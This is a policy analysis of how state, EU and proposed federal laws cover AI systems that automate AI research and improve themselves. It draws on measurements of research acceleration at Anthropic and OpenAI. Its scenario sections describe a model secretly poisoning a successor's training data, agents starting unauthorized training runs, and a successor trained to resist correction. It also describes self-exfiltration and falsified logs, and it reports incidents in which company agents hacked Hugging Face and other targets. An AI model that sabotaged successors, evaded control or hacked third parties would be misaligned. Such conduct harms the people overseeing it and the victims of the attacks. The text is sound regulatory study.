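Anthropic uses a different measure and estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the 26% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

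### Whether models choose good experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the skill that the last column of the table depends on. They gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result. The same separate coding agent did the programming in every run, so a model's coding ability did not affect its score.

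Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. The 24 human experts used the same coding agent under the same limits, with at least two experts on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly from problem to problem. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, in which efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, so the recent gains are mostly in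 reaching a good answer sooner.

The problems were also tidier than real research, because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts never tried this harder version. Laboratories also run experiments on thousands of chips at once, which a test on one chip cannot reproduce.

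None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. This may be because problems that people can work on with one chip in 40 hours don't require new ideas, rather than because models only recombine known ones.

TasteVal did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. For a separate benchmark, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 matched the preferences of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves.

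### Whether AI development has sped up overall

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

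The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, that would mean it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI assistance.

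The share due to AI is the least certain part, because METR could not run a controlled experiment. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. But a new training technique can also speed up progress. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, and that the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The first of those models appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so they do not obviously explain the change after October 2025, though another technique could.

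Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR's finding is better evidence of a real speed-up than the counts of agents, tasks and dollars, because it measures the models the research produced.

Forecasts of what comes next differ by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) records a unanimous view, as of November, that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, which makes nearly full automation of the company's research plausible by the end of 2027. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median date for full automation, 2040,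 and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029.

### The features that matter for law

Self-improvement happens inside companies, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warned that an "intelligence explosion" could take place there without outsiders detecting it. Outsiders now know something about the pace at OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly because both companies chose to publish figures and Anthropic gave METR access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to follow how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

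Self-improvement is also gradual. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and no single day in that period marks the start of self-improvement. A legal threshold of, say, 50% would depend heavily on how "leading a task" was defined and who measured it.

The work also does not depend on a single model. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and over the following week the computing power it gave to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that reduction. A rule that applied to one model could likewise move the research to another.

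Finally, self-improvement directly produces capability, and finishing a model three months early does not in itself hurt anyone. The danger is that the new model may be too capable for the company's safeguards, or that a model with hidden aims may have helped to train it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, because of uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". OpenAI also acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Deaths or damage from either danger might come months after the research that caused them, and through a different model from the one that did the research.

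## How far the state laws reach self-improving systems

A word search of the three acts' operative sections finds no mention of self-improvement, "recursive" or "automated research". In AGORA's copy of California's act, the word "research" appears only in the legislature's findings and in a plan for a public computing cluster. The acts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly use it in their exceptions for academic work and for outside study of a model.

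The acts might still reach self-improvement indirectly through four provisions: the capability thresholds that companies set for themselves, the duty to assess risk from internal use, the part of the catastrophic risk definition about evading control, and the compute test.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A large developer chooses its own capability thresholds under item 2 of its framework. If it includes one for AI research, it must do whatever it committed to in the framework once a model reaches that threshold, for as long as the commitment stands. A developer that leaves AI research out can reasonably defend the omission, because research skill does not by itself kill anyone or destroy property.

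Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how much work such a threshold takes to define. Anthropic considers its threshold met in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

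For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Finally, it must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still faster progress.

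"Progress" here means growth in what the models can do, so making researchers twice as productive, for example by helping them write code twice as fast, would not necessarily double its rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

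Under a July 2026 revision, the threshold is not met if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools but continues at the old rate with them, even though the tools have doubled the pace. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue without accelerating, and it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which it admits has been difficult to put into practice. A state that relied on the threshold would therefore not be alerted to a laboratory where AI did most of the research but progress stayed steady.

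Anthropic has since concluded that it has met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced this in a securities filing on November 10 and based the conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. In a safety document dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the filing concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

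That difference could affect whether Anthropic has to get an outside review of its Risk Report. It promises one if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions keep readers from judging the report's conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. Read literally, a conclusion about future models does not make any present model highly capable, so it might not trigger the review. METR has reviewed parts of the August report anyway.

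At this threshold, Anthropic also plans to log and analyze all critical AI development work, complete ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and improve how it tests its safeguards by attacking them. None of these plans would slow its research. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations involving competitors. For example, if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of them, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

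OpenAI and Google DeepMind used different thresholds in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April, had two levels. A model reached the lower level if its effect, compared with 2024, was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. That level required stronger security. The higher level covered fully automated AI research, and OpenAI promised to halt further development if a model reached it, until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

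Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also distinguished substantially accelerating AI progress from fully automating it. It defined full automation as the ability to do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a cost comparable to the team's. The company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. Both companies may have changed these terms since.

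Under those definitions, the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. For example, an excellent engineering assistant would reach OpenAI's lower level long before it met Anthropic's test. The consequences would also differ, because OpenAI's 2025 text included a halt and Anthropic's current policy has no unconditional one.

As with Anthropic's old pause commitment, states can enforce these promises under the acts only if a company repeats them in the framework it adopts to comply.

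The threshold has also changed often. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025 and revised it in February, April and July 2026. Before the February 2026 revision, once a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) wrote on February 10 that its newest model had not crossed that level, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The July version was still current on December 2, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

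*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, defends the February rewrite on balance, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. That is a reasonable defense of a voluntary policy, but it is also a good reason for legislators not to depend on voluntary policies.

### The duty to assess risk from internal use

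Someone who thinks the acts already cover self-improvement could argue as follows:

1. A company that uses a frontier model to build its next model is using the first model internally.
2. A large frontier developer must assess the risks of internal use.
3. The acts therefore cover self-improvement.

The first premise is sound. Kwon and Casper treat the automation of AI research as a leading example of internal deployment, and the acts do not exclude research from internal use.

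The second premise omits the word "catastrophic". Item 10 of the framework and the internal-use summary both concern catastrophic risk from internal use, not how much of the research AI does or how fast the research goes. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a large developer must assess whatever catastrophic risks arise when its frontier models do AI research.

A company's models might lead 20% of its research in January and 90% in December. The company could assess the risk every quarter, honestly judge it to be low each time, and report that judgment in all four summaries without giving either percentage. An official reading the summaries could not tell this company from one that had stayed at 20% all year.

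The narrower duty still covers some of the most serious dangers. The definition of catastrophic risk requires that a developer's use of "a frontier model" contribute to an incident involving "a frontier model", but the two need not be the same model. If model A helps train model B, it could plant a hidden flaw in B's training data. A year later, B might escape its developer's control and shut down hospitals. The company's use of A would then have contributed materially to the disaster, so an assessment of A that ignored its influence on B would be incomplete.

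Anthropic's policy describes the danger that models AI companies use extensively might manipulate the training of successor models and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. This risk is easier to call foreseeable because a company can test for such sabotage, for example by checking whether a model secretly alters training data.

Speed is harder to fit into the definition. Suppose A cuts the time needed to build B from twelve months to four, and the company needs eight months to prepare safeguards for a model as strong as B. B will then exist for four months without those safeguards. The company could say that this danger belongs in its assessment of B, since it can avoid the danger by not using B until the safeguards are ready. That is plausible, but it means no one has to consider the effect of A's speed until B has been built.

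The assessments may also become less trustworthy as automation increases. Anthropic warns that by the time models can automate AI research, they may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, which could leave the evidence open to manipulation. The acts do not require a company to disclose who or what carried out an assessment, so California could receive a summary of tests that a model designed, ran on itself and interpreted.

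An obvious remedy would be to require companies to assess every use of AI in AI research, even if they see no catastrophic risk. The main objection is that this would cover ordinary engineering. AI code completion contributes to AI research if the code trains a model, and so do AI summaries of research papers. If 3,000 employees each made 40 AI-assisted software changes a day, the company would have 120,000 uses to assess daily.

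This is a strong objection to requiring an assessment or approval for each use, but a much weaker one to reporting totals. OpenAI and Anthropic already estimate how much research their agents complete, and a quarterly figure would not interrupt an engineer's work.

The law could also leave out small uses. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover certain internal models that pose much greater risks than those it has already analyzed, including any it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A tool that suggests lines of code would not meet that description. Legislators would still have to define the terms, because a company could otherwise have a manager approve a research plan each week and say that the work was not fully autonomous.

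### When a self-improving system evades control

The third behavior in the definition of catastrophic risk is a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Most self-improvement does not fit this description, because the company has asked for it. If executives tell a group of AI agents to design, train and test the next model, the agents are following instructions, even if no employee understands how the new model works.

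Human control can become very weak even if no AI system evades it. A researcher who has to approve 400 proposals from agents in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The acts mention conduct with "no meaningful human oversight", but only in connection with cyberattacks and crimes such as murder and theft. AI research is neither, so even a fully automated research program would not meet that part of the definition.

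Whether an agent has evaded control depends on the limits that people set for it. Three examples show how the outcome could vary:

- **An unapproved method.** An agent trains a model in a way its supervisors would not have chosen but had not forbidden. This is probably not evasion.
- **An unauthorized training run.** An agent has permission to analyze results but starts training a new model on spare computers. This probably is evasion, especially if the agent had to get around a permission system.
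- **A weakened successor.** Researchers tell an agent to train a new model to accept correction, and the agent secretly changes the data so that the new model will resist it. This is the clearest case, since the agent has undermined the developer's control over both models.

The possible harm from the evasion must also reach the catastrophic threshold. If the unauthorized run produced a model that could only sort photographs, the risk would be trivial. The weakened successor would pose a more serious risk if it could attack power grids or help make a biological weapon. If the agent hid its work from the company's monitoring, the company might also have to report a deception.

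This part of the definition therefore covers an automated research program that dangerously disobeys its developer. It does not help a state learn how many obedient agents a company has or how much the company relies on them.

### The compute test

Suppose model A, the frontier model from the earlier example, was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations plus 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. A then designs model B, which the company trains from scratch with 6 × 10^25 operations. Even though A designed it, B is not a frontier model because its training falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

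B could still be more capable than A. If A found a way to make training three times as efficient, B's 6 × 10^25 operations would achieve as much as 1.8 × 10^26 operations with the methods used to train A. This kind of self-improvement weakens the compute test because better algorithms let a company get the same ability from less computing.

The company remains a frontier developer in California and New York, whose definitions cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. Illinois's definition uses the present tense, covering a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" one. If the company trained only smaller models from then on, it could argue that it no longer met the Illinois definition. The state might answer that the present tense describes what kind of company this is, particularly if the company still uses A.

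The act would not cover B even though the company would still be a frontier developer, so the company would not have to file a transparency report or incident report on B. The company's internal-use summary could omit B even if B took over all the company's research and designed a model C. The act would still cover the use of A, but only until the company retired it.

The gap also affects the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires the incident to involve a frontier model. A disaster that B caused alone would not count, even if A had planted the flaw that led to it. The earlier sabotage example meets the definition only if B is also above the threshold.

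If the company instead built B by modifying A, B would be a frontier model. The count includes computing used on the earlier model, so the same 6 × 10^25 operations would bring the total to 1.7 × 10^26.

It is less clear whether the law counts computing that AI agents use before B's training begins. The agents may run experiments on small models to find a good design, or produce synthetic data, meaning examples one model writes for another to learn from. The table includes the computing used for both in B's total.

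| Computing used to produce model B | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training B from scratch | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Model A writing synthetic data for B | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Agents' experiments on small models | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

B is a frontier model only if both additions count. A regulator could note that the acts require the total to "include" the original training run and later modifications, which suggests the list may be incomplete. California's act also requires courts to interpret it liberally. The company would reply that everything on the list changes the model itself, while an experiment on a small model trains only that small model.

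The company seems to have the stronger argument about experiments. Synthetic data is harder to decide because B learns directly from it. The acts expressly count reinforcement learning, in which a model typically produces many attempts at a task and training rewards the better ones. If B used 3 × 10^25 operations to generate attempts during its own reinforcement learning, those operations would presumably count. But if A generated similar examples beforehand, the company could say it was only running A. A company near the threshold could therefore lower its total by having a different model generate the examples.

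Counting experiments would also raise the question of how to allocate their operations among models. If the same experiments helped a company design five models, it could add all 2 × 10^25 operations to each model's total or divide them equally, adding 4 × 10^24 to each. With the second method, B's total would be 9.4 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

California's Department of Technology could address these questions in its annual review of the definition of "frontier model". The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Counting experiments would do badly on all three criteria. Synthetic data would be somewhat easier to count, because a company should know which model generated the data and roughly how much computing that took.

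A better solution might be to leave the count unchanged and extend the internal-use duties to any foundation model that a large frontier developer uses to develop other models. B would then be covered once the developer began using it to develop C, regardless of B's size. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is a precedent because it is not limited to frontier models. The extension would need an exception for minor uses, for the same reason that a duty to assess all AI-assisted research would need one.

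### What developers could report about automated research

The public learned that Anthropic had met its research threshold because the company updated its prospectus while preparing to sell shares. None of the three acts required Anthropic to disclose this. A company with no plans to go public could reach the same conclusion about its own research and tell no one outside the company.

The table lists several kinds of information that states could ask for. Anthropic has proposed that the public be able to follow the first three. The fourth resembles what METR tried to measure at the company, and the last would use companies' existing thresholds.

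| Information | What a state would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI performs | How far automation has gone | Companies define and count tasks differently |
| How well people oversee the agents | Whether supervision keeps up with the work | A hasty approval can look the same as a careful one |
| How the company divides its computing power | How much goes to research and how much to customers | It does not show whether people or agents directed the research |
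| Rate at which models improve | Whether automation is producing faster progress | More computing or a new training method can have the same effect |
| Notice that the company has met its own research threshold | When the company itself sees a major change | The company can set the threshold very high |

No single figure would be enough, because a company might report that agents did 80% of its research when it had given them thousands of trivial tasks and its models were improving at the usual rate. An official would have much better reason to ask questions if the share of research done by agents, the rate of improvement and the computing devoted to research all rose together.

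The notice would be the easiest to provide and probably the most useful at first. A company that already tracks a threshold would need no new measurements and could explain in a few pages how it reached its conclusion. The notice should also cover conclusions about expected models. Otherwise, a company in Anthropic's position could say it had nothing to report until a particular model crossed the threshold.

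Companies could object that such figures would help competitors, since a sudden rise in research computing might reveal that a new model was coming. Sending the figures through the confidential channel for internal-use summaries would address most of this concern. It would be harder to ensure that officials had the expertise to interpret them. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's data, could not say precisely how much of the company's acceleration was due to AI.

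New York's office may be able to start requiring reports on the pace of research under its power to add reporting requirements that serve the act's purpose. A company could argue that the act's purpose is to manage catastrophic risk, and that the pace of research is a different subject. The office could answer that it cannot judge how quickly such a risk might grow without knowing how quickly the models are improving. It could also cite the legislature's finding that timely reports help the government monitor the emergence of advanced capabilities, though that finding is about incident reports.

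Reporting would not slow a company's research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a roadmap that Anthropic published on October 19. In it, the company treats the speed of research as a separate policy question from the safeguards on individual models, and suggests that rules against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development.

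*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, goes further. It proposes legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Such a rule would apply to self-improvement directly, even if no one had identified a catastrophic risk and the company did not plan to release the model.

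## European law and federal proposals compared

A mandatory wait like the one Amodei proposes would need new legislation. Other governments have tried or are considering different ways to cover internal use, deception and self-improvement. The European Union's AI Act is law and gives regulators some power over the models themselves. The most detailed federal proposal in the United States is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that borrows much of its text from California's law and would displace that law.

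### The European rules and their enforcement

The AI Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is essentially a set of weights, while a system adds components for using the model, such as a user interface or access to other software. The heaviest duties for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk. Model B in the earlier example, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, would fall below the state threshold but above the European one.

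Companies that provide such models must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or they learn that it will. This notice can come before training ends. New York and Illinois will register companies, but none of the three states requires notice of an individual model before release.

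The Act states these duties broadly. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out more detailed commitments that companies may sign. OpenAI has signed. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other means.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

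The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, a Commission spokesman responded to the year's incidents by saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Euronews described lab incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

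### Whether the AI Act covers internal models

Much of that dispute comes from the wording of Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. The article covers companies that put AI systems "into service" in the Union, and the Act defines this to include supplying a system "for own use". For general-purpose models, however, the article mentions only placing them "on the market".

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, considers the question open but argues that the Act covers most internal use. The main argument runs as follows:

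1. A company that gives its staff in the Union an internal AI system puts that system into service for its own use.
2. A general-purpose model has to be part of a system to do most useful work, such as running code or starting experiments.
3. Under Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
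4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply to the internal model.

The second premise is sound, since an internal research model needs access to the company's code and computers. The third is weaker because it rests on a recital, which in European law can help explain an article but cannot override it. An opponent could say that the legislators included own use for systems but left it out for models in the same sentence, so the omission must be deliberate. Pistillo replies that the Act would then, oddly, cover a company's weaker, specialized internal systems but not its most capable ones.

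Recital 97 of the EU AI Act makes an exception to the duties when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

Someone who wants the Act to cover frontier models would read that sentence as canceling the exception for them. A company would answer that the "relevant" obligations are those that begin when a model reaches the market, so the sentence does not help decide whether an internal model has reached it. The first reading fits the order of the sentences better, because "always" comes after the exception and so most naturally limits it.

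The Commission takes a middle position in its guidelines, counting a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A coding assistant that writes much of a company's commercial software would probably qualify, while a model that schedules meeting rooms would not. A model that trains the company's next commercial model is a harder case, though the company could not easily argue that this work is inessential to its products. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

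AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* takes the opposite view, that neither the Act nor the Code covers models that a company trains and uses only for its own AI research. It calls this a crucial gap because such models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

Whether the Act applies also depends on where people use the model and its output. If a company trained a model in San Francisco and only its California staff used it, the company would not be supplying it for use "in the Union", but it would be if engineers in Dublin could log in. Pistillo adds that the Act covers systems abroad whose output people use in the Union, so sending the model's research results to a Paris office might be enough for the Act to apply. A company could try to avoid the Act by keeping both the model and its results away from European staff.

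The dispute matters most for models that a company never releases. When a signatory plans to put a model on the European market, the Code requires it to assess systemic risk throughout the model's life, including during development, and to continue developing or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. In the earlier example, where staff use a model from February and customers from September, those commitments would arguably cover the seven months of internal use.

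The AI Office might still learn little during those months. The law firm BCLP explains that signatories must send the office a detailed report on a model before placing it on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for a purely internal model, the office would mainly receive the company's general safety framework. California's quarterly summaries may also contain little detail, but they must cover internal use.

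### The exemptions for research

The Act has two research exemptions that a company might invoke for an internal model. One, Article 2(8), exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. It does not cover work that the model does for the company. A week of tests before staff start using a model would be exempt, but the months of use that follow would not be if internal use counts as putting a system into service.

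Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company developed and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company might argue that this covers a model that only does AI research. Pistillo disagrees, because a recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and building a better commercial model is product-oriented.

The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave in order to study it would be scientific research. Using an agent to find ways to run the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

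Pistillo acknowledges problems with the analogy. Scale is an unreliable guide to whether a project is scientific, since the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is both enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose can be unclear too, because a training method that someone discovers out of curiosity may end up in next year's product.

The word "sole" should resolve many cases without a definition of science. A company that uses a general-purpose model for both AI research and legal work does not use it for a single purpose. A model built and used only for AI research would be a harder case, and a company that wanted the exemption would have a reason to build one.

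### What the Code adds on self-improvement and deception

The Code addresses self-improvement more directly than any of the state acts. It names loss of control as a systemic risk and lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of such risks. A signatory therefore has to evaluate its covered models for these capabilities, whereas the state acts let each developer decide whether to have a threshold for AI research.

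A signatory's report on a model must also describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The AI Office could therefore learn from the reports that one model had helped to build another. The three state acts don't require any document that would reveal this.

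Signatories still have much of the discretion that companies have under the state acts. Kwon and Casper explain that signatories define their own levels of risk and decide what risk is acceptable. Signatories must update a report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their case for the model's safety, so a series of small changes could fail to trigger an update, as under the state acts. The reporting measures described above do not require a company to disclose how much of its research is done by AI or how much faster that research is going.

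The state acts address deception more explicitly than the Code does. According to AI Frontiers, the Code's serious incidents include deaths, severe harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and major cybersecurity breaches. A model that only falsified its activity logs would not fit any of these categories. Under the state acts, its developer might have to report the deception, but only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

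When an incident qualifies, the European process is faster than California's and continues for longer. According to BCLP, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They must then send further reports until they have resolved the incident, whereas updating a report is optional in the three states.

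### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that the Act's reporting duty probably covers the breach if one interprets the Act according to its purpose, but that a more literal reading could exclude it.

Legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems and never adapted it to models. The only listed harm that might cover the agents' theft of data is "serious harm to property or the environment", but property here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

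The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI takes this example to suggest that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. It finds the Commission's reading compelling because incident reports are meant to inform regulators about systemic risk, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

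The incident must also involve a model that the Act covers. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it publicly on July 9, two days before agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI then had to include the research model in its report because a report that omitted it would be of little use.

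This is a weak basis for a reporting duty. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, yet its involvement is the clearest legal reason to report the other 95%. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that it had no duty to report under European law. LawAI would extend the duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the Union, but doubts whether the current Act supports this.

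If the five-day period began on July 20, when OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach, a report would have been due on July 25. California's deadline, counted from the same date, would have been ten days later.

OpenAI's conduct in other cases suggests that the European duty does not guarantee disclosure. In May, its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software registry, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about this, and that the company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty is partly to blame. It recommends clearer definitions and some protection from penalties for companies that report.

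The Act allows European regulators to share information with their American counterparts, so US officials could learn about an incident that no American law required the company to report.

### What federal law covers now

The United States has no federal law like the three state acts, but more general laws apply to some of the same events. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, might cover a company whose AI agents break into someone else's computers. LawAI thinks this argument is plausible, but courts would have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. For example, a company that expected its agents to stay inside a test environment did not intend a break-in. LawAI wants prosecutors to test the argument and Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause unauthorized access.

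Even with that change, the hacking law would not replace a safety law, because it applies after a break-in and does not require a company to assess its internal models beforehand. It is also poorly suited to cases where a model deceives the engineers who gave it access to their own systems.

Securities law has covered AI self-improvement once, when Anthropic disclosed to investors that it had met its research threshold. The June 2026 federal arrangement is voluntary and creates no duty that a court could enforce.

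An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights. The department would test for loss of control and for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Kwon and Casper find a weakness in the bill's enforcement. Its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody, and the department cannot request the weights of an internal model it does not know exists.

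### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, keeps California's definitions of a frontier model and deployment and most of its definition of catastrophic risk. It changes which companies count as large frontier developers and so have the heavier duties. To qualify, a company would need both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $3 billion in that time would qualify, although its revenue would be far below the states' threshold of $500 million a year.

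A new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise but not lower these thresholds and the 10^26 threshold for models. The Under Secretary therefore could not extend the law to powerful models trained with less computing as training became more efficient.

**Incidents without injury.** The bill would require developers to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. They would have 72 hours from when they reasonably believed an incident had occurred. The bill does not define loss of control, but any sensible definition would surely cover agents that leave a closed test environment and attack another company. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach whether or not the agents had deceived it.

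The bill copies the states' category for deception almost word for word, including the condition that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model falsified its logs but stayed where it was supposed to be, the developer would have the same reasons as under the state laws to doubt whether it had to report this.

**Internal use.** A large developer's framework would have to cover how the company decides whether to use a model internally. The state laws require this only for decisions to use a model "extensively" internally, and they don't define that word. The company would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of "an assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. "An assessment" suggests more strongly than the states' "any assessment" that an assessment must exist. State attorneys general could choose to receive these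 summaries, whereas California's attorney general now has no clear right to see such summaries.

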